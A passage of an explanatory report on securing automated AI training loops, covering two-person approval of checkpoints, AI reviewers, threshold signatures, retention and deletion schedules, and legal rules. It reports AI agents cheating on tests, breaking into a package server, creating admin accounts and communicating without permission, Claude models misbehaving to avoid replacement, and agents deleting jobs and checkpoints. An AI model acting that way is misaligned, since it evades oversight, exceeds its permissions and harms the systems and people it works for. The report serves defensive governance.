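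Two further NIST controls affect the choice of approvers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* recommends dividing duties so that nobody can abuse their privileges without an accomplice, which is the reason to exclude researcher 18. Under *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, both approvers must have the expertise to judge whether a change is correct, so a manager who signs whatever the team recommends doesn't qualify.

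In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues apply AC-3(2) to operations on the most capable models and on the keys that protect them, partly to make up for the limits of private vetting.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) calls for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. Employees would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a reason, much as Anthropic's rules for weights now require. Anthropic wrote that even young AI laboratories could adopt this rule, but gave no figures on how often such a rule stops an attack.

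The most detailed two-person rule is for source code. At the highest of four levels in SLSA's *Source*, two trusted people must agree to every change in a protected branch, the version of the code from which an organization builds its product. The change's author may be one of them. Approval covers only the final revision, so a later edit needs another review. It also applies to only one context, so code approved for one project needs new approval in another. The gate for candidate 137 follows both principles. SLSA gives an example of what a second reviewer might catch: a contractor at the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap added code that redirected funds to themself.

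SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent that writes a change can't count as one of the two trusted people, and two humans have to review it.

### How much a second approver adds

Let c be the chance that an approver is compromised, because they are working for an attacker or because someone else controls their account. If c is 1% and the two approvers are independent, the chance that both are compromised is

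c² = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

A single approver would leave a risk of 1%, so the second appears to make the gate 100 times safer. But this assumes that an honest approver rejects every bad request. Let h be the share of bad requests that an honest approver waves through. If the attacker may be the first approver, the chance of success becomes

c × (c + (1 − c)h)

which is about 0.5% when h is 50%. The second person then only halves the risk.

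A bad request may also come from a loop agent, for example one that has found a way to cheat on the test. In that case, neither approver needs to be compromised, because two honest people can each wave the request through. The chance that it passes is

(c + (1 − c)h)²

| Bad requests an honest approver passes (h) | The first approver may be the attacker | A loop agent nominates a bad candidate |
|---|---|---|
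| 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 25.5% |

The middle column includes the 1% chance that the first approver is an attacker, while the right column assumes that a bad nomination has already been made. Careless approval of bad nominations is a far greater danger than bribery.

No one has published a value of h for checkpoint approvals. A rough comparison is the hospital practice of having two nurses check a dangerous drug before one of them gives it. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If the second check explains the whole difference, it missed 71% of the errors. Nurses' slips differ from a saboteur's request, but the figure suggests that assuming h is 50% isn't especially pessimistic.

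The wider evidence from hospitals is weak. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates overall. Most of the comparative studies in that review did not establish whether the two checks were independent. A second nurse who hears the first read out the dose may simply confirm it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a documented check is not necessarily independent. It also lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons staff skip the procedure.

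When two people share responsibility for a check, each may also rely on the other to do it. The gate can counter this by hiding each approver's decision until both have written down their reasons, and by keeping their names with the approval. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more carefully and relied less on automation.

Two approvers may also collude. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that requiring a second person increased corrupt behavior in a standard corruption game. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side, which made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. These games are a poor guide to how often employees would collude over a checkpoint, but Schikora's result is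 a reason not to treat two approvals as proof of honesty.

The approvers are not independent if they collude, or if one stolen administrator account gives access to both their laptops. If an attacker who has compromised one approver has a 10% chance of also having compromised the other, the risk with perfectly careful honest approvers is 1% × 10% = 0.1%, ten times the earlier figure.

Choosing the two approvers at random makes collusion harder. A pool of ten approvers contains 45 possible pairs, so a single corrupt pair has a 1 in 45 chance of receiving a given request. But if an attacker can submit two requests a day, the corrupt pair has about a 74% chance of receiving at least one within 30 days. The gate should therefore record every refusal and send a resubmitted candidate back to the people who refused it.

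### When reviewers have too much to read

If two people each spent half an hour on every one of the 200 daily candidates, the reviews would take 200 person-hours a day, the full working day of 25 people. Reviewing only the two candidates that the loop selects for promotion takes two person-hours. Limiting approval to promotion also answers part of the Athanor team's objection to approving each experiment, because the gate does not apply to experiments.

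In code review, the volume of changes can grow faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

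| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. These figures don't directly measure h, because a reviewer may read carefully and still approve without comment, but most of the added reviews left no evidence of thought.

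The company saw no sudden fall in quality, and the share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, which supports the view that much human review is unnecessary. He and colleagues caution that such measures miss security incidents and slow damage to the code. They would be even less likely to reveal a hidden behavior in a checkpoint, because a bad code change often breaks something, while a model with a backdoor works normally until someone triggers it.

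*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines a survey with interviews of 24 developers with heavy review loads. Overload led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who had adopted AI review were no less likely to struggle to keep up. At one extreme, the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

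Two requests a day would not overload the approvers in the hypothetical loop, but the number could rise if several loops share one pool of approvers or agents learn to nominate every slightly better candidate. The approvers would then face the same pressure as code reviewers. The developer can limit daily nominations so that agents have to choose their best candidates.

Reviewing only the most important cases may also have a weakness. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian hospital units, those that double-checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those that checked every drug. However, units that checked no drugs did not differ clearly from units that checked every drug, so selective checking probably doesn't explain the result. Units with many errors may have introduced the checks in response, or may report errors more openly.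 In the loop, the remaining 198 candidates also go through the automatic checks, and the key service prevents them from becoming trainers.

Even an approver with enough time may not understand the request. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. They quote OpenAI staff who say that researchers barely read raw code any more. They also found that human review comments per line of code had fallen in leading open-source AI projects. They propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work must explain its design, process and results to independent auditors without help from AI. If they can't, the developer pauses any release that depends on the work until they can.

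An auditor could do the same with a random sample of approvals. If 10% of approvals came from people who didn't understand what they were approving, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them, by the formula used for re-running training segments. The invented loop makes about 180 promotions in 90 days, so this would mean auditing about one in eight. Bodkin and colleagues suggest limiting each meeting to ninety minutes, giving short notice so that people can't cram, and keeping the results out of performance reviews. They don't report a trial of the method, so its benefit is unproven.

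The developer can also measure h directly by planting bad requests. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which an AI would attempt sabotage to test whether a developer's oversight systems catch it. In the invented loop, security staff could submit a candidate whose test results contain a visible contradiction. If approvers passed 5 of 20 such requests, h would be roughly 25%. The gate would have to cancel these approvals automatically so that no planted candidate is promoted.

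### An AI system as one of the approvers

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, answers at any hour and can read the whole training log. In Chen and colleagues' alignment experiments, a second model already approved or rejected the code before each run. A careful AI might also be a better check than a careless person. Suppose an AI misses 10% of the bad candidates that loop agents nominate, independently of the human approvers, for whom c is 1% and h is 50%.

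| Who decides | If the AI misses 10% | If the AI misses all |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 25.5% pass | 25.5% pass |
| One person and an AI | 5.1% pass | 50.5% pass |
| Two people, and an AI that can only block | 2.6% pass | 25.5% pass |

Replacing one person with the AI cuts the risk to a fifth if its errors are independent, but doubles the risk if the AI cannot detect the fault. The second case is plausible in an automated training loop, because the AI may share an ancestor or training data with the candidate and therefore have the same fault. The candidate's records may also contain text that steers the AI toward approval, and an attacker with a copy of the AI could test requests privately until one passes. A model from another developer is less likely to share the candidate's faults, but it would have to read some of the company's most sensitive records.

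SLSA allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", automation that an organization authorizes for narrowly defined tasks and that nobody can influence alone. One example is Dependabot, which updates software libraries. A model that the loop keeps retraining can't meet this definition, because the loop itself influences it. A frozen model with a known digest comes closer if two people approved it for the role.

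In the table, adding an AI that can block requests but not approve them is never worse than relying on two people alone. If the AI wrongly stops one good candidate in ten, staff in the invented loop have to look into only one false alarm every five days. The main danger is that the approvers start to rely on it, a concern that developers also raised in *Level Up!*. If its presence raised h from 50% to 80%, 64% of the bad candidates it missed would pass. The approvers should therefore see the AI's findings only after both have recorded their own.

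### Requiring k of n signatures

Software that counts approvals fails if someone tampers with it, for example, if an administrator changes the required number from two to one. Thiergart and colleagues therefore allow split knowledge, in which no single person has the whole secret, as an alternative.

A threshold signature scheme gives each of n people a share of one signing key, and any k of them can produce a valid signature. For k = 2, the shares can be points on a straight line. If the key is 7, a program might choose the line y = 7 + 3x and give five people the points (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16), (4, 19) and (5, 22). A person with one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point cross the vertical axis at every possible height. Any two people can combine their points to draw the line and find that it crosses the axis at 7. For a larger k, the program uses a curve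 that takes k points to determine.

Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed value. Each signer calculates part of the signature from their own share of the private key, and a program combines k parts into one signature without reconstructing the key. Anyone can check that signature with a single public key.

Choosing k and n means balancing security against availability. The table assumes that each person has a 1% chance of being compromised and an 80% chance of being reachable, independently of the others.

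| Scheme | Chance that enough people are compromised | Chance that enough people are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 64% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 94.2% |

When any 2 of 5 approvers can promote a checkpoint, an attacker can use any of ten pairs, so the risk is ten times that of a fixed pair. Requiring 3 of 5 may be better for a trainer or judge, because the loop can keep using the current model while it waits for approval.

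Many threshold signatures don't show who signed, so the gate must also check each approver's personal signature to confirm that the right people took part and that researcher 18 did not. The SL5 draft also requires one approver from the most thoroughly vetted group, which an ordinary 2-of-5 scheme can't enforce. The developer could instead use two keys, one for that group and one for everyone else.

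### Emergencies

Most emergencies require stopping a checkpoint, which one person should be able to do alone. In the hypothetical loop, the security officer can block any promotion or withdraw a checkpoint's role. The developer can keep an earlier checkpoint with a valid approval for each important role, so that no one has to rush a replacement.

Occasionally that won't be enough. Suppose the model that monitors the company's agents fails at night, its replacement has the same fault, and only one approver is reachable. For such crises, NIST describes emergency accounts that an organization can activate quickly, without the normal authorization. It recommends that these accounts expire automatically after a fixed time rather than stay open until an administrator closes them. It also lists them among the accounts that an organization may want to prohibit because of the added risk.

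In an emergency, the hypothetical developer could let the on-call approver promote a checkpoint to internal use without a second approval. The promotion would lapse after four hours unless a second person confirmed it. The software checks would still apply, and the key service would alert the other approvers at once. The emergency rule should not cover trainers or judges, since pausing the training jobs is safer than letting an unreviewed model influence them. It should also bar the promoted model from writing to the training data or code, so that the model's influence does not outlast its permission.

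## Keeping and deleting checkpoints

Each day the hypothetical loop promotes two of its 200 candidates. If the developer keeps the other 198, a thief could copy any of them, and some may have weak refusals or a known defect. But once the developer deletes a candidate, investigators can no longer test what it could do. A retention schedule sets in advance how long to keep each kind of checkpoint.

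### Reasons to keep a checkpoint

The most immediate reason is to be able to go back, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training.

Old checkpoints also help staff find out when a fault entered. Suppose the latest promoted checkpoint cheats on its tests, and it descends in a single line from 180 promoted checkpoints made over 90 days. Staff test the middle one. If it cheats too, the fault is older, so they test the middle of the earlier half, and so on. They need at most

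⌈log₂ 180⌉ = 8

tests to find the first faulty checkpoint, provided the fault never disappeared once it had arrived. If the developer had kept only one checkpoint a week, staff could narrow the search only to a week in which the loop made 1,400 candidates.

The break-in at Hugging Face suggests how far back such a search may have to go. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on July 19, 2026, started the investigation that linked the company's agents to the break-in. The first known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file to the package server was on April 20, 90 days earlier. Agents later used that server as a message board. OpenAI also reviewed the recorded reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model involved. Agents had communicated without permission at a fairly constant rate throughout the run, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data with other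 agents, rose sharply as training went on.

Reviewers can find such a trend in saved text, but to test an explanation for it, they would need checkpoints from different points in the run. After the incident, OpenAI also wrote a new test that measures how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. Developers can run a new test on an old checkpoint only if they have kept it.

A lawsuit can also force a company to keep material it would normally delete. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers suing the company might need them as evidence. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A plaintiff could similarly ask a court to order a company to preserve checkpoints.

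### Reasons to delete one

The main reason to delete checkpoints is that someone could steal them. Leftover files can also help a later intruder. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key, decryption material and code for forging credentials, which earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's cache. They used these to regain administrator access. The incident didn't involve a checkpoint, but the agents could have picked up a forgotten copy of one just as easily.

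Privacy is another reason to delete checkpoints. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) got GPT-2 to reproduce people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. So even after a dataset is deleted, any checkpoint trained on it may still contain some of its personal information.

Cost matters less than one might expect, at least for the weights. The table counts a single copy of everything.

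| What the invented loop keeps | Per day | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the 2 promoted checkpoints | 0.4 TB | 36 TB |
| Weights of all 200 candidates | 40 TB | 3.6 PB |
| Full training state of all 200 at the end of training | 280 TB | 25 PB |
| Full training state of all 200 jobs every 50 steps | 6.7 PB | 605 PB |

Ninety days of weights take up 3.6 petabytes (PB), or 3,600 terabytes. Storing them costs $2,400 a day at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month. Training would cost about $164,000 a day if every job used 256 GPUs for 96 minutes, as candidate 137's did, and each GPU cost $2 an hour. Keeping the weights would add about 1.5% to that.

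For all 200 jobs, one day of the states needed to re-run individual segments (last row) takes up almost twice as much space as 90 days of weights. The developer doesn't have to keep those states if training is deterministic.

### A retention schedule for the invented loop

The following schedule assumes deterministic training. The periods are illustrative, since no published standard sets them.

| Class | How long to keep it | Number in storage | Size |
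|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer values and the rest of the training state | 1 day | 200 | 240 TB |
| Ordinary candidates | 7 days | 1,358 | 272 TB |
| Random sample of unpromoted candidates, two a day | 90 days | 180 | 36 TB |
| Parents of promoted checkpoints, two a day | 90 days | 180 | 36 TB |
| Promoted checkpoints | 90 days, or longer while in use | 180 | 36 TB |
| One promoted checkpoint a week, after its 90 days | Two more years | 104 | 21 TB |
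| Reduced-refusal models made for tests | Until the tests end, at most 3 days | Few | 0.2 TB each |
| Released models | Indefinitely | Few | 0.2 TB each |
| Anything under investigation or a legal hold | Until the hold ends | Varies | Varies |

Excluding the last three rows, this comes to about 640 TB. It includes 2,002 complete models, compared with 18,000 if the developer kept every candidate for 90 days.

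Keeping an ordinary candidate for seven days gives the loop time to retest it or build on it. When a job names a candidate as its parent, the registry has to extend the candidate's deletion deadline. Otherwise, a deletion program could remove a checkpoint that a verifier still needs.

The random sample corrects for the bias in the promoted checkpoints, which all passed the loop's tests and so can't show whether the loop was producing more and more candidates that failed. The weekly checkpoints are for faults that take longer than 90 days to surface, like the Claude Opus 4.6 incident that Anthropic missed for about seven months.

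The schedule reduces the risk of theft, but by less than it reduces the chance of exposure, because a thief needs only one good checkpoint and the schedule keeps the promoted ones, which are the most worth stealing. Under the earlier illustrative assumption that one copy in 10,000 ends up with the wrong access settings, the chance that at least one is exposed falls from 83% for 18,000 copies to 18% for 2,002. To protect the checkpoints that remain, the developer should move those the loop no longer uses to separate storage that no training job can reach, and require two people to approve any release of their keys.

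### What to keep after deleting the weights

The developer should keep four records about each checkpoint for many years.

| Record | What it is good for later | Size per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Recognizing an exact copy that turns up elsewhere | 32 bytes |
| Provenance record | Finding the data, code, parents and descendants | 10 KB |
| Evaluation results | Showing what the developer knew about the model, and when | 10 MB |
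| Access log | Showing who loaded or ran it | A few KB |

For 200 candidates a day, these records add up to about 7.3 TB in ten years, roughly the size of 37 checkpoints.

A digest can't identify a leaked copy that somebody has quantized or retrained, as had happened to the Mistral model that leaked in 2024. To recognize such copies, the developer could also keep a random sample of a million weights (2 MB) and compare it with the weights at the same positions in the leaked file. Quantization changes the values only slightly, so the two samples would still be very similar.

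With deterministic training, the developer can also recreate a deleted checkpoint. Repeating candidate 137's job would cost about $820 at the assumed GPU price, while storing its weights for 90 days costs $12. Deleting is therefore cheaper as long as staff need fewer than about one in 70 of the deleted checkpoints again. However, the parent, the data, the code and the same type of hardware must still be available. Anyone with access to those inputs and enough GPUs can recreate the checkpoint, so a developer that wants to get rid of a dangerous model also has to restrict access to its parent, data and code.

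### Deleting a checkpoint safely

Deleting the file in the main storage area leaves the cached copies, the backup and any derivatives. A safer procedure has six steps:

1. A program uses the lineage graph and the access log to list every copy and derivative of the checkpoint.
2. It checks whether an investigation, a legal hold or a descendant still needs any of them.
3. The key service stops releasing the checkpoint's key, and a waiting period begins.
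4. Two people approve the deletion.
5. The key service destroys the key, and storage programs remove the encrypted files.
6. The key service signs a record of the deletion and enters it in the log.

It is easy to miss a checkpoint when shutting down a model family. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down all work with the model family behind the Hugging Face break-in. It then found another checkpoint from the family, which few people were using, and shut it down on July 29.

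During the waiting period before permanent deletion, no job can load the checkpoint, but two people can still restore it. The period might be seven days for an ordinary candidate and 30 for a promoted one. This delay protects against mistakes like the one made by the Anthropic agent that deleted other people's jobs, and gives staff time to notice an attempt to destroy evidence.

About 194 ordinary candidates expire every day, too many for two people to examine individually. The two can instead approve a daily list in which the program highlights anything unusual, such as a checkpoint that somebody wants to delete early. If an alert comes in, any member of the security staff should be able to stop all deletions at once.

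Destroying the key is cryptographic erasure. It is one of the methods covered by the US government's guidance on disposing of data, written by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, also known as NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2. NIST defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Cyber Compliance Watch, a website about security rules, summarizes the three main methods:

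- Clear overwrites the storage that users can reach and protects against casual recovery.
- Purge protects against laboratory attacks, for example through cryptographic erasure.
- Destroy makes the device itself unusable, for example by shredding it.

Cryptographic erasure suits a training loop because each checkpoint has its own 32-byte key. Destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including copies in backups that are hard to edit and on rented machines that the cloud company has taken back. Overwriting would take 200 seconds per copy at 1 GB per second, and the developer could overwrite only the copies they could find and reach.

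According to NIST, Revision 2 shifts the emphasis from individual disposal decisions to a program for the whole organization. This emphasis suits a training loop, because cryptographic erasure depends on how weights and keys were handled before anyone decided to delete a checkpoint. Erasure fails if a job ever wrote the decrypted weights to disk, if an evaluation server cached them, if a backup of the key service still contains the key, or if an intruder copied the key earlier. The developer should therefore let jobs decrypt weights only in memory and include the key service's backups in the deletion procedure.

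A deletion record for an invented candidate might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Day 84, candidate 61, with its root digest |
| Copies found | 4: training storage, two evaluation servers, backup |
| Derivatives found | One 4-bit version, deleted under its own record |
| Reason | End of the 7-day period |
| Holds | None on day 91 or day 98 |
| Key | Number 16,661, blocked on day 91, destroyed on day 98 |
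| Approved by | Two named people, as part of the list for day 98 |
| Signature | Key service, with the number of the log entry |

The signature shows that the key service reported destroying the key. No record can rule out another copy of the weights, because copying leaves no trace in the original.

### Write-once storage

Write-once storage lets users add files but not change or delete them before a set date. Cloud companies enforce this in software. Amazon's Object Lock, for example, has a "compliance" mode in which even the account's highest administrator cannot delete a file early, and a "governance" mode in which people with special permission can. US stockbrokers have long had to keep their records in write-once storage, though since a 2022 rule change they may instead use a system that logs every alteration.

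The loop's agents should not be able to delete their own checkpoints, and write-once storage is a simple way to prevent it. Even an agent with no hostile intent can destroy evidence. The Athanor agents, for example, often deleted checkpoints just to free disk space. An agent that can delete its failed candidates can also hide from the approvers how many it tried.

The storage also has to be inaccessible to the agents. In OpenAI's case, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created on the package server. Agents with administrator access could have deleted any log kept on that server.

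Write-once storage suits records better than weights. If agents could lock 40 TB of checkpoints a day for ten years, they would fill 146 PB with files nobody could delete, including any that the law requires the developer to delete. The training platform should therefore write the records to write-once storage itself and keep the weights in ordinary storage. If some weights have to be tamper-proof, for example as evidence in an investigation, the developer can encrypt the file, lock it and keep the key elsewhere. Destroying the key later makes the locked file unreadable.

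### Orders to delete models built on unlawful data

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has several times made companies delete models as well as the data used to train them.

| Year | Company | What the FTC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | Collecting Facebook users' data by deception |
| 2021 | Everalbum, a photo storage company | Training face recognition on users' photos without proper consent, and keeping photos of people who had closed their accounts |
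| 2022 | WW, formerly Weight Watchers | Collecting children's data through a diet app without their parents' consent |
| 2023 | Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company | Letting staff view customers' private videos and using the videos to train algorithms without consent |
| 2023 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Using face recognition that falsely identified customers as shoplifters |

None of these cases involved a large language model. The orders against Everalbum and WW covered any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with the data, and in an automated loop that wording could cover many checkpoints. If dataset B in the earlier lineage example had been unlawful, the wording would clearly cover candidates 2 and 3, which contain weights trained on it. It would arguably also cover candidates 5 and 6, which learned from candidate 3's answers but not from B directly. The longer such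 a dataset goes unnoticed, the more checkpoints descend from it, so the developer should keep a checkpoint from before each new dataset is introduced and can then restart from one the unlawful data did not affect.

European regulators have a similar power. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, wrote that a regulator may order the erasure of an unlawfully developed model if that is proportionate and lesser measures are not enough.

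A settlement may also require a company to delete data but not models, as when Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its files of pirated books.

An order to delete can conflict with a duty to keep evidence, so the Cambridge Analytica order exempted material that a government agency or a court still needed. A training loop's deletion program needs the same exception, with access to the retained checkpoints limited to the people handling the case.

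### Preserved and deactivated models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of every model it would use extensively in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and that some Claude models had acted badly in tests to avoid replacement. It also thought models might have interests of their own. The promise doesn't oblige the company to keep old models running for users.

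If the hypothetical developer made the same promise and counted every promoted checkpoint as extensively used, it would have to store another 146 TB each year permanently. The promise would not cover unpromoted candidates, which make up 99% of the loop's output. Keeping an old model usually becomes less dangerous over time, because a thief gains little from a model weaker than those anyone can download. But a developer keeping the promise must still preserve the decryption keys as carefully as the files.

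Developers can also keep a checkpoint but restrict access to it, as OpenAI did with the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that the company had "deactivated" the model. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted it from research access.

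By the time of its August technical report, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It had also moved the affected family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations and begun encrypting the checkpoints with new keys. It did not report deleting the weights or set a date for doing so.

Keeping the models is sensible for an investigation. METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research were examining the models' behavior, and nobody can query a model after it has been deleted. The drawback is that a model with proven hacking skills still exists and needs protection.

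### Keeping documents and keeping weights

The laws that apply to large AI developers are much more specific about documents than about weights.

| Text | Documents the developer must keep | What it requires for weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Model documentation for 10 years after release; incident records for at least 5 years | Protection until the weights are public or securely deleted |
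| California's SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published safety documents for 5 years | A published account of how the developer secures unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, for 5 years | The same |

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights and to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, also includes limits on unmonitored access and protection against insiders. These duties don't apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

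Under the code, secure deletion is one of two ways to end the duty to protect a model, which implies that developers may delete weights. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model to evaluate it, but this power does not create a general duty to keep old versions.

METR also quotes the Commission's guidelines, which count everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model. The hypothetical loop's 200 candidates a day would then be versions of one model, so the developer would not need 200 sets of documentation. It is less clear how the rules apply to checkpoints that never leave the company. The code's ten years start when a model goes on the market, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in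 that incident.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including all later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A common estimate for training is six calculations per parameter per token, so the invented model would pass the threshold only after about 167 trillion tokens. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders.

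Amendments signed in March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act into line with California's law, effective January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier text from the New York State Senate would have required developers to keep their full safety protocol for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps only the five-year rule for unredacted information.

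The deadlines for reporting an incident differ more.

| Text | Deadline for the first report | Does weight theft count if nobody gets hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious security breach | Yes |
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in danger | No |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours if lives are in danger | No |

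Under both US laws, developers must report the theft or alteration of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, even if someone copies every checkpoint of a frontier model. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends dropping that condition, so that developers would have to report any theft or malicious alteration of a covered model's weights within 15 days.

None of the three texts requires a developer to keep a model's weights, and company policies rarely do either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found measures to secure weights in 11 of 12 published policies, but how long to keep weights is not among the nine elements it compares. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights is also separate from its legal commitments. Its summary of the framework it wrote for SB 53 covers protecting weights and responding to incidents.

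A voluntary schedule could still become binding, because both state laws require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a large developer's framework said that it keeps promoted checkpoints of its frontier models for 90 days, it would have to keep them that long. New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

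The rules on evidence come closest to imposing a general duty to keep weights. In US federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information. If it destroys the information to deprive the other side of it, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the information was unfavorable to the company. The rule does not mention checkpoints, but its wording is broad enough to include them. In the invented loop, the legal department might have less than a week to stop the deletion program before it destroys an ordinary candidate's key.
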